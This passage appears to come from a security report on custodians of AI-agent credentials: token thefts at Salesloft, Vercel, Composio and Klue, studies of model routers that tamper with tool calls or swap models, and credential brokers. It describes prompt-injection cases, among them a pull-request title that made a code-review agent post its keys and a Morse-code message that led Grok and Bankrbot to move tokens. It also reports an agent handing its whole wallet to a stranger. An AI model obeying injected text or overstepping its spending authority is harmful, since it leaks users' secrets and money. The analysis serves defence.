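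Accounts of when the attack began conflict. Trend Micro first put the start in June 2024, which would have meant 22 months of undetected access, then corrected it to February 2026. The February date comes from reports that a Context.ai employee downloaded Roblox cheating scripts and was infected with Lumma Stealer, malware that steals saved logins. Trend Micro lists Context.ai's bulletin among the sources confirming the infection, but Context.ai begins its account there with the March intrusion and does not mention malware. Vercel gives no starting date for the break-in at Context.ai, so the March intrusion is the earliest event that either company has confirmed.

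It is also unclear when the stolen secrets first got out. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, but one customer reported that OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked API key on 10 April, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, and it is not evidence that Vercel knew of the breach by then. If the report is accurate, at least one key was circulating nine days before Vercel told anyone to replace theirs.

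Vercel first said the breach affected a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts after searching its logs more widely. It has not published a total. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

### Which of the five tests failed?

Vercel's customers had not chosen Context.ai, and most had probably never heard of it, so the second column of the table has to cover two custodians.

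| Test | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Failed: an administrator's consent covered every later export | Failed: one employee consented for a company account, and nobody asked Vercel's customers |
| Limit | Failed: the tokens allowed bulk export of whole categories of records | Failed: the employee allowed everything, and Vercel's default left secrets readable |
| See | Partly passed: Salesforce kept a log, but customers learned of the theft from notices | Failed: Context.ai overlooked the stolen tokens, and customers had to wait for Vercel |
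| Revoke | Passed for OAuth tokens, for anyone who knew there was a reason; slow for API keys | Passed for the Google token; slow for the variables, which customers had to replace one by one |
| Leave | Passed for customers who had also cancelled their connections | Failed: deleting a Vercel account left the stolen secrets working |

The Leave row depends on the difference between closing an account and cancelling a credential. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not make them safe, because the database or payment company that issued a password would still accept it. According to Sophos (2025), Secureworks, a security firm it owns, retired its copy of Drift and all the connections in April 2025, four months before the export.

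The lack of limits on the tokens did the most damage. The thieves exported Cloudflare's data in three minutes, so an access token that expired after an hour would not have prevented the export, and neither would an alarm that a person has to answer. Shorter lifetimes would have helped more against the whole campaign, which lasted over ten days and reached hundreds of accounts. But the thieves also had Drift's refresh tokens, which they could use to get new access tokens. In the Context.ai case, the employee may have granted access as early as June 2025, and the token still worked in March 2026.

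Once the thieves had a working token, only a narrower scope would have protected Cloudflare's support cases. Sophos used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, so it had no Salesforce token to steal. For most customers, leaving out that connection would have defeated the purpose of the product, but a token that could add new leads without reading old support cases might have been enough. It is not clear who chose such broad access, because Salesloft decided what access to request and each customer's administrator decided what the Drift connection could reach.

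Salesforce could also have rejected the tokens based on the network addresses they were sent from. After the theft, Salesloft published the addresses that Drift uses and told customers to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. The attackers had connected through the anonymising network Tor and rented servers. A customer who had restricted Drift's tokens to Drift's addresses beforehand would probably have blocked them. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, recommends in *First Drift, now Gainsight* planning on the assumption that attackers will find any key or token.

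### How pooled tokens spread the damage

The attackers stole 700 companies' Salesforce data with one break-in at Salesloft, because all the tokens were in the same environment. The stolen data contained more credentials, such as Cloudflare's 104 tokens, which were in its support cases. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers' main aim was to harvest credentials like these. Google warned that attackers could use such credentials to reach the victims' clients and partners. Suppose Ana had once included her password in a message to a shop's support desk. If the shop kept its support cases in Salesforce and used Drift, the thieves could have her password, even though she had never heard of Salesloft.

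The Vercel breach spread in a similar way. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project on Vercel has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects may keep 500 to 1,500 credentials there. Each one can give access to a separate system, such as a database, a payment account or a mail service that can send messages in the company's name. Two consents were enough to connect Context.ai's servers to those systems, one by an employee and the other by a developer who accepted a default setting.

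This makes the incentive problem worse than it is in the spending model, which includes only the losses of the custodian's direct clients. Salesloft had contracts with Drift's customers but not with the people whose messages were in those customers' support cases, and Context.ai had no contracts with Vercel's customers. Neither company had to consider those people's losses when it decided how much to spend on security.

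### Composio and Klue, 2026

In May 2026 attackers broke into Composio, whose main business is holding credentials for AI agents that other companies build. It also connects those agents to outside applications. Composio (2026) reports that the attackers tried many combinations of exploits until they got into an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems and reported failing connections. They used this tool, in effect a confused deputy, to reach the automated systems that repair connections, and from there ran their own code in the environment where agents' tool calls run.

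The attackers obtained 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts this at 0.3% of its active connections, which implies about 1.7 million in total. It also found that the attackers probably had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to access Composio.

Composio noticed its breach much sooner than Salesloft or Context.ai had noticed theirs. It announced the breach on 21 May and advised customers to check their GitHub activity for a window of about eight hours that day. It then revoked tokens across about 100 applications. Some tokens could not be revoked through the issuing company's standard interface, and for most API keys the users had to act themselves, so Composio asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI and Shopify, to cancel exposed keys. It also warned that deleting a connection in Composio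 does not necessarily cancel the token at the provider.

Many of those users had never dealt with Composio directly. Hyperagent, an agent company, used Composio to connect to its customers' data, and learned late on 21 May that the breach affected some of those customers' GitHub tokens, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Composio first indicated to another client, Hatz AI, that it was not affected, according to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*. Late on 23 May, however, Composio advised all its customers to replace their keys and reset every connected account, and Hatz disabled the integrations. A specialised vault can thus detect a theft within hours but still need days to determine its extent. Composio has since redesigned its storage and offered customers control of the encryption keys.

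The theft at Klue, a business-intelligence company, in June 2026 resembled the one at Salesloft but was much shorter. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connected Klue to its customers' software, and collected the customers' Salesforce tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut the attacker out that morning. The attacker still got data from several customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens* lists the security firms Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium among them.

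Restricting tokens to the custodian's own IP addresses would probably have worked at Salesloft, but it would not stop an attacker who is already working from one of those addresses. Klue's case shows this gap, because the suspicious activity that Salesforce reported came from Klue's own integration service.

### Is there evidence about the custodians' motives?

No published account contains evidence that a custodian's staff took part in a theft or profited from it, but most of what is known comes from the companies themselves or from investigators they paid. Google was in an awkward position over Drift because it owned the investigating firm and ran one of the services whose tokens the thieves had used. Companies also tend to attribute the decisive mistake to others. Vercel traces its breach to Context.ai, while Context.ai points to Vercel's settings. But Cloudflare accepted responsibility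 for choosing Drift and apologised to its customers.

Neglect is harder to rule out than dishonesty. While repairing Salesloft's systems, Mandiant replaced secrets that it found in the program code. Klue's attacker used an old credential that probably should no longer have worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI coding company OpenCode told some customers that intruders had got into an old system it was shutting down, possibly exposing the keys it stored for Anthropic, OpenAI and other model providers. These all look like maintenance that a company postpones when the losses would mostly fall on others. After their breaches, Salesloft and Klue both stopped using the type of GitHub token that the attackers had used, which suggests that earlier protection would have been affordable.

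That evidence is biased, though, because investigators report on the companies that attackers got into, not on those that were equally careless and escaped or were careful and withstood an attack. None of the breached companies has published what it spent on security beforehand, so nobody can say whether Salesloft spent less because its customers would bear most of the loss, or spent a reasonable amount and was unlucky.

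Salesloft's first notice is similarly ambiguous. By 20 August Salesloft knew enough to cancel every Salesforce connection, but it told customers only of a "security issue". It may have been protecting its reputation, or it may not yet have known that the thieves had copied anything. Customers reading the notice that day could not tell which, and Cloudflare learned only three days later that its own data had been stolen.

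## How often do intermediaries abuse the access they are given?

In the thefts at Salesloft, Vercel and Composio, the custodian was also a victim. A custodian that misuses its own access leaves fewer traces, and its customers can rarely look for them. Researchers have measured such misuse for one kind of custodian, the model router, because anyone can open an account with a router, send it bait and watch what happens.

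### How a model router works

A developer who wants an agent to use models from several companies can connect it to a router instead of to each company. The router accepts requests in one format, picks a provider, forwards the request and returns the answer. Customers get a single key and bill, a fallback when a provider fails, and sometimes lower prices or access from a country that the provider doesn't serve. Routers, also called relays or gateways, include Amazon's Bedrock service, open-source programs such as LiteLLM that companies run themselves, and individuals who resell access.

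When an agent connects directly to a provider, encryption hides the traffic from everyone in between. If the agent uses a router, its encrypted connection ends there. The router decrypts each request, reads where it should go, and encrypts it again for a second connection to the provider. Answers return the same way. The router therefore has access to everything in plain text, including the agent's instructions, the files it has read, any passwords in those files, and the model's tool calls, which are structured commands that the agent's software carries out.

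Suppose Ana's travel company uses a cheap router. Her refresh token stays on the company's server, but whenever the model reads her messages, they pass through the router, along with any password-reset links they contain. The router's operator could also alter a reply to make the agent buy a ticket.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, note that users let a router read their traffic so that it can forward it, but never agree to let it change what their agents do. No mechanism in common use allows the first while preventing the second. Requests can also pass through several routers in a row, and the customer chose only the first. Any one of them can alter a tool call without the others detecting it, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

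### What did 428 routers do with planted credentials?

For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and executed every tool call it returned while monitoring for unexpected connections and file changes.

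The researchers baited the traffic with their own Amazon Web Services (AWS) login keys and the private key of an Ethereum wallet holding a small sum. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They counted an AWS key as misused only if someone later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
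|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Someone used a planted AWS key after it passed through | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.25%) |

Testers found 27 of the 428 routers (about 6%) doing at least one of these things, or fewer if some routers appear in the table more than once. Some of the routers that inserted code hid this from testers, so the true number may be higher.

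The sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show whether paying reduces abuse. If paid and free routers inserted code equally often, at about 2%, the chance of finding at least one offender among the 28 would be 43%. The lack of credential misuse among paid routers is also weak evidence that they are safer, because at the free routers' rate of 4.25%, the chance of finding no misuse among 28 routers would be about 30%.

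The wallet held less than $50. Whoever emptied it risked exposure for that sum, so by the earlier inequality the expected penalty, *qD*, was below $50. One would expect this of someone with little business to lose.

### How careless operators expose their customers

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a router's operator is merely careless about the source of its capacity. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to run 100 million tokens (billing units of text, not access tokens) through GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one of which exposed several credentials. The logs don't show whether a router operator or someone unrelated was using the key, but an operator who relies on a leaked key exposes its customers' traffic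 to whoever controls the account.

For the second test, the researchers set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people later built them into working routes, whose users had no way to know that their requests had reached a stranger's server. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious router operator could have run its own commands on those machines.

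People who run their own router avoid the reseller but still have to trust the router's software. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* also describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address they chose.

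### What can a tampered reply make an agent do?

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, recorded a coding agent working on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the recordings with one malicious tool call inserted into each run. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious commands, writing faulty code, stealing data and installing harmful packages. Inserting every call into all three tasks made 1,200 runs per setting.

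Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the inserted calls in the ten configurations tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the inserted call never passes through the model. Some configurations have a second model review each action, but the review requests went through the same router. The tests left out the mode in which Claude Code asks a person to confirm each step, so the result applies to agents working without supervision.

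The agents still completed most of their tasks. Their success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four underlying models, so a developer who checked only whether the bug was gone would probably not notice anything wrong.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the usual checks on code would reveal sabotage. In fixes for the web framework Django, their router changed the agent's code to introduce a security flaw. A hidden security test failed in 69% of these runs, compared with 10.5% of honest ones, though the 69% comes from only 60 runs on 12 bugs. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the inserted flaw. Both papers measure what a router could do, and neither estimates how many operators do it.

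### Which defences work on the customer's side?

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help, and Fu and colleagues tested two. An allowlist permits only commands that use approved web domains and software packages.

| Defence | Test by Liu and colleagues | Test by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Blocked every attack and 1% of harmless commands, but failed every time against an attacker who knew the rules | Blocked 31–44% of attacks; 30–44% of the calls it blocked were harmless |
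| Automatic screening for unusual tool calls | Flagged 89% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones, with 6.7% false alarms | Not tested |
| Review by a second model | Not tested | Blocked 39–64% of attacks; 9–53% of the calls it blocked were harmless |
| Log of every request and response | Prevents nothing, but shows afterwards what was exposed | Not tested |

The allowlist did much better in the first test because all the attacks there involved a web domain or a package, which are what an allowlist checks. Many of Fu and colleagues' attacks, such as those that wrote faulty code into a file, involved neither. The second model needed its own direct connection to a provider. All the figures come from attacks the researchers wrote themselves, so they are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against real operators.

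None of these defences protects secrets in the requests, because a router can copy them without changing anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) draws the same conclusion and proposes running the router's forwarding code in an enclave that the customer can check. Until routers work this way, customers can keep passwords and keys out of anything the model reads.

If providers signed their replies, customers could detect alterations. In Luo and colleagues' design, the provider's side signs each tool call, and a small program on the customer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. Email uses a similar method, DKIM, to let recipients check which domain sent a message. In tests, the design rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar method in April 2026 and knew of no major provider that offered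 it.

### Do routers deliver the model they charge for?

A router can also profit by sending requests to a cheaper model than the customer paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that use their own accounts and don't disclose where requests go. They found 17 such services that had been used to produce results in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them. They put a set of questions to 24 combinations of service and model, and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. The method was right 96% of the time on test services whose models the researchers knew.

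Two of the services sold something as GPT-5 that behaved like a small open model. Another product sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the larger GPT-4o, so not every mismatch saved the seller money. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the three resellers.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their method recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. It also recognised 97% at one gateway, but only 13% at another. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices implied, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. One of the eight charged $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 at OpenAI, because its published price was higher.

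*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, from 20 routers selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked each router 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with the official ones. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the others, a gap that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. They retested 35 pairs of router and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven pairs gained or lost a flag. One full-price router that had matched the official Astra fell 25 percentage points behind it, and it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded.

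A flag doesn't prove that the router switched models. Added instructions, stricter refusals or a different setting can also change the answers.

Wu and colleagues also compared the input tokens that each router reported with the official count for the same request. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens. For one short question, the official service counted 36 tokens and three of the routers counted about 4,400. The routers may have added hidden text to the request or simply inflated the count. At the six routers whose account balances the researchers could read, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. One of these six had reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for them, and a customer who checked the bill against the price list would have found nothing wrong. Nearly all the extra was cached input, which that router billed at a tenth of the normal rate.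 Cached input accounted for about 11 of the 40 cents it charged for the Astra requests.

These differences are far more common than the theft that Liu and colleagues found. That fits the incentives, because serving a cheaper model earns a little on every request and few customers can detect the switch.

### How far do these findings apply to other custodians?

Liu and colleagues studied a cheap resale market. Most of the routers they tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. They did not test enterprise or invitation-only services. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a wider trade that includes farms that open accounts in bulk, resellers of unused quotas and brokers of fake identities. Zhang and colleagues could not identify the operators of 15 of their 17 resellers, and four of the 17 have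 since closed. Because theft is mostly tempting to people who don't expect to stay in business, these rates probably overstate how often an established company would steal.

Bait has the opposite bias, because it catches only thieves who use what they took. It misses an operator who copies a key and keeps it for later, or who sells customers' conversations. A newly opened test account also has little worth stealing.

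Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions, but this doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2% of routers tampered with replies, a sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Their requests also contained no credentials, and they note that their tests can't detect stored conversations or misused keys. Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls, although the request had forbidden them. These calls were harmless, and none appeared in the second round.

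The rates are also per router, not per customer. One dishonest router with a hundred thousand users would do more harm than eight with no users, but none of the studies measured how much traffic each router carried.

None of these studies tested a token vault, an agent company or a wallet provider. The evidence on established custodians consists of breaches, such as Composio's, and disputes over the use of customers' data, such as those involving Unrollme and Plaid. This evidence shows that neglect and conflicts of interest occur, but it gives no rate for them or for deliberate theft.

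Planting bait credentials at the established vault companies would not reliably show how often such companies misuse access, because there are too few of them. If researchers tested ten vaults and nobody used the credentials, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 vaults with no misuse. An employee who planned to steal would also probably choose a valuable account over a new bait account.

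A principal can still test its own custodian with little effort. Ana's travel company could place an AWS key that nobody should use among the messages its agent reads. An alert that the key had been used would show that someone had copied it, but not whether that was the router's operator, an employee or an intruder.

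## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

A model router can copy any password or key that the model reads, and so can an attacker who gets text or code to the agent in some other way. A credential broker keeps the key out of the agent's reach by making authenticated requests on the agent's behalf.

### Why take credentials away from the agent?

Anyone who can get an agent to read text may be able to make it publish a key it holds. Techzine reports that in 2026 a researcher named Guan tried this on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes on GitHub. Guan wrote instructions into the title of a proposed change. The tool treated the title as part of its instructions, ran the commands, and posted its Anthropic key and its GitHub token in a comment. GitHub starts such tools automatically, so the attacker only had to open the proposal. Anthropic rated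 the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Ganesan writes that crafted titles hijacked several other coding agents in the same way.

Agents also expose keys when nobody is attacking them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task, sampled at random from a marketplace of about 170,000. They ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials and found problems in 520, of which 83 were malicious and the rest careless. Nearly three quarters of the careless flaws were debugging messages that printed a credential. In ordinary software, such a message appears on the developer's screen, but agent frameworks feed printed output back to the model, so someone who can question the agent can ask it for the key. Even after a key was removed from the original skill, independent copies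 often still contained it.

Other programs on the same machine can also read the keys. Ganesan describes malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them. Agents also cause more keys to be exposed. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells scanning for leaked secrets, according to which code changes made with AI help leaked secrets at twice the human rate in 2025.

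### How a broker would fetch Ana's mail

Suppose the travel company moves Ana's refresh token out of its agent and into a broker. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker for API keys and remote logins that works in six stages. Adapted to a search of Ana's mailbox, they are:

1. The agent's software opens a session. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't just claim to be the agent.
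2. The agent asks for permission to do one kind of thing, such as reading messages from the airline. It refers to the stored credential by name.
3. The broker compares this with its rules and grants it, refuses it or asks a person. If it grants the permission, it gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
4. The agent sends the handle back with the actual search. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that this is not a replay of an earlier request, and that the search stays within the permission.
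5. The broker gets an access token from Google if it needs a fresh one, attaches it to the request and sends it.
6. The broker removes any credential from the reply, passes the messages to the agent, and records the event in a log designed to reveal later changes.

The fourth stage needs the most care. If the agent could choose the destination, an attacker could have it send the request to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the token. CapSeal therefore fixes the address and type of request in advance, rejects any login header that the agent supplies, and checks the content against a template. For remote logins, the broker runs the approved command itself, because if it only signed the login challenge, the agent could run any command once logged in.

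A broker can also set narrower limits than the service offers. Ana's token covers her whole mailbox, but the broker can refuse any search that isn't for messages from the airline. A Gmail search returns message numbers, which don't reveal the sender, so the broker also has to fetch each message and check who sent it before giving it to the agent.

Simpler brokers leave most of this out. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which a small program next to each agent adds the keys to outgoing requests. The keys had previously been scattered through settings files, some of them readable by any user of the machine. The program also restricts the destination, number and size of requests.

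All of this fails if the agent has another way in. The guarantees in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) depend on the service rejecting changes from anyone except the broker. The owner of a cloud account can often enforce this, because the owner decides which identities may change it. Ana's airline accepts anyone who has her password, so if an old copy of the password remains in one of the company's files, a hijacked agent can use it to log in directly, and the broker will have no record of the login.

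### Renting the broker

A company that doesn't want to run its own broker can rent a token vault, which is a hosted broker for OAuth tokens. Ana connects her Gmail account once, and the vault keeps the refresh token. The travel company then has to prove to the vault that it is asking on her behalf. OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020, provides a common format for this. Software hands in one token and gets another back. The request can include a subject token, which identifies the person, and an actor token, which identifies the software acting for that person.

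When Ana is signed in, the exchange could run as follows. The travel company's login system gives the company's server a token that identifies her. The server sends this to the vault as the subject token, with the agent's own token as the actor, and requests read access to Gmail. The vault checks both tokens, then uses the refresh token Ana left with it to get an access token from Google.

The vault can then return the access token or make the request itself. If it returns the token, the agent company holds a bearer token, and the Drift theft showed how much a thief can export before one expires. If the vault makes the request, the token stays in the vault, but all the mail the agent reads passes through it. A company's choice of vault therefore determines whether a second business sees its customers' messages.

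Overnight work is harder. If Ana wants the agent to watch for a schedule change while she sleeps, the company may have no current login token to give the vault. The vault could issue a long-lived token for Ana when she first connects, or accept the company's own key together with her customer number. A leaked long-lived token exposes one customer, but a leaked company key, roughly the kind that Composio's attackers probably reached, exposes all of them. Either way, the company's server holds a vault credential instead of a Google credential. That is an improvement because the vault can restrict and cancel its own credentials, but an attacker could still steal one and use it.

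Newer standards do not remove the problem. One of them lets an employer's login system vouch for an agent at other applications, but Ganesan notes that it depends on the user's login session. Asking Ana to confirm each request on her phone would work only while she was awake.

### What have tests of brokers measured?

At least four groups have published tests of brokers they built. He and Yu ran theirs on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. They measured the delay it added, how quickly a revocation took effect, and its security when they deliberately caused faults. The other three focused on whether an agent can obtain or misuse a credential.

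Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups in which the agent held the credentials directly. They used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal an API key or use it at an unapproved address, then ran the same tests with a remote login key. Both ordinary set-ups revealed the API key in every trial, and CapSeal never did. None of the three systems leaked the login key or used either credential without authorisation. The published confidence intervals imply about 100 trials per test of unauthorised use. The experiment is good evidence that a broker keeps an API key secret. It is no evidence that the broker's limits prevent misuse, because the prompts caused no misuse even without a broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have administrator control of the machine.

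In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Corvic staff report a September 2026 test of their company's own commercial vault. They wrote down what each of 16 probes should find, then ran code in the vault's isolated environment. The code found no credentials in its settings, in 12 places where programs usually store them, or in its own outgoing requests, but a request to GitHub still succeeded. Three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no credential, and OpenAI's response indicated that the request had none, so the vault had not attached the GitHub credential to these other requests.

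All 16 probes turned out as expected, but one of the two connectors did not work. A public source of economic data required its key in the web address, but the vault put it in a header, so the agent got no data. Nothing leaked. Corvic's staff did not test several harder cases, including whether an approved site could redirect a request, with its token, to another site, and whether the vault keeps one customer's credentials apart from another's. A failure to keep them apart would make the vault a confused deputy, using one customer's credentials on behalf of another.

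*Delegation Without Trust* tests the limits on use more directly. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, but they tested a separate program of about 160 lines. They also wrote the default runtime for comparison, in which the agent passes one broad token to its helper agents and the model decides what is allowed. An attacker who controlled the model's output succeeded with all four attacks on the default runtime:

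- turning the agent's own authority to the attacker's ends
- replaying a stolen token from elsewhere
- obtaining permissions that the task didn't need
- acting through a compromised helper

The broker blocked all four. In 2,000 randomly generated cases in a simulated environment, a compromised helper could carry out any of 8,100 actions under the default runtime and 1.5 on average with the broker. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned, so it would stay the same in a larger environment, while the 8,100 would grow.

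The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Random forgeries almost never pass a cryptographic signature check, so the forgery result mostly rules out a crude programming error. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. None of these tests involved a language model.

Although the testers wrote the losing runtime themselves, it is roughly what a developer gets without extra work. They also ran LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three confines a hijacked agent by default. MCP's authorisation rules offered partial protection. Kim and colleagues also found that agent software still handles secrets in an ad hoc way. The test does not show how a carefully configured system would compare.

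### Permitted requests that do harm

Corvic's staff scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, before and after adding a vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for secrets pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for malicious instructions hidden in content, and from 20 to 15 for connectors with too much authority. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a vault hides the token, and a hijacked agent can use the token without seeing it.

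A theft in May 2026 shows how expensive this can be. Grok, the chatbot on X, had a cryptocurrency wallet that another bot, Bankrbot, could spend from. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that raised its permissions. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message, which contained an instruction to Bankrbot to transfer three billion DRB tokens. Grok posted the decoded text, and Bankrbot made the transfer. The tokens were worth about $150,000, though OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $155,000 to $180,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* emphasizes in its headline that nobody had compromised a private key. Like a broker, Bankrbot had the power to spend, and it accepted a request from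 a source it was set up to obey.

An agent can do the same without an attacker. Lobstar Wilde, another agent with a wallet, sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320.

A cap on the amount or a list of approved recipients could have stopped both payments. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that such a check works no matter how someone persuaded the agent, because it depends only on the payment. Both the check and the power to change it have to be outside the model. In Grok's case, a stranger could raise the permissions by sending a token, so a limit that the same token could lift would have been useless.

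Limits on mail are harder to write than limits on payments. Suppose a message in Ana's inbox tells the agent to find her airline's password-reset link and include it in a web search on the attacker's site. The agent is allowed to read mail from the airline and to search the web. A mail broker would record only an ordinary read, not where the link went. A broker that handled both connections could stop mailbox contents from going to outside sites, but that would also block some useful searches, such as one for the hotel named in a confirmation. Requiring Ana's signature for one exactly described action helps with purchases, but she could hardly sign for every message the agent reads.

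### What the broker's operator can do

In CapSeal, the same component grants permission, enforces it and records what happened. Jin and colleagues list the broker, its rules, its store of secrets and its log among the parts that everyone has to trust. A hijacked agent can't go around this single checkpoint, but the checkpoint doesn't protect against its own operator. The operator of Ana's broker could take her refresh token, read her mail and record nothing, and Google would receive a normal request with a valid token. Ganesan observes that a secret in a vault is still a bearer token, so a copy works from anywhere. As Composio's customers discovered, an intruder who takes over the broker gains the same powers.

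The broker that He and Yu designed stores less for a thief to find. At the moment of each change, it creates a short-lived credential limited to that operation, and it refuses the change if nothing on the path can enforce the agreed limits. It also marks each approval as used before contacting the service, so if it crashes halfway through buying Ana's ticket, the agent has to get a new approval unless the broker can prove that no purchase went through. But He and Yu still count the broker among the trusted components, because anyone who controls it can have it create credentials.

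A better log would at least make abuse easier to detect. In Ganesan's unbuilt design, each signed request includes a fingerprint of the log up to that point, so every service that receives a request holds evidence against anyone who later rewrites earlier entries. This would help Ana only if her airline and mail provider adopted it. It also would not catch an operator who copied an ordinary token out of storage and used it directly, because it covers only requests that go through the broker.

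### Where should the broker run?

An organisation can run a broker on its own servers, as in *Caging the Agents*. An individual can run one on a laptop, and CapSeal is built to run on the same machine as the agent. The third option is to rent one from a vendor.

| Test | On the organisation's own servers | On the user's device | At a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The organisation decides which requests wait for a person | The user can confirm on the device, but an intruder with administrator rights could fake this | The vendor relays the question and the answer, and the service sees neither |
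| Limit | Rules hold against the agent, not against the organisation's administrators | Rules hold unless the agent gains administrator rights | Rules hold against the agent; only the token's scope holds against the vendor |
| See | The organisation has the log, though an administrator might edit it | The user has the log, though malware might edit it | The vendor has the log; the service may have a separate one |
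| Revoke | Immediately at the broker, and also at the service | The same, but only at the service if the device is lost | At the service; deleting a connection at the vendor may leave the token working |
| Leave | The organisation changes software and keeps its credentials | The user connects the accounts again on a new device | Every user may have to connect again |

The first column applies only to the organisation that owns the servers. If the travel company runs its own broker, the company is better protected from its agent, but Ana's position hardly changes, because the company is still a third party holding her credentials. She would have to run the broker herself to become her own custodian.

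If Ana runs it herself, there is no conflict of interest, because she bears the whole loss if it fails. But in the spending model, someone with $7,000 at stake should spend nothing on security, because spending is only worthwhile above $5 million. In practice, Ana gets some free protection from the makers of her computer and its operating system, and attackers have less reason to target her than to target a vault. A small business with no security staff is worse placed and may well do better with a vendor, because it has enough at stake to attract attackers but not enough to pay for a good defence.

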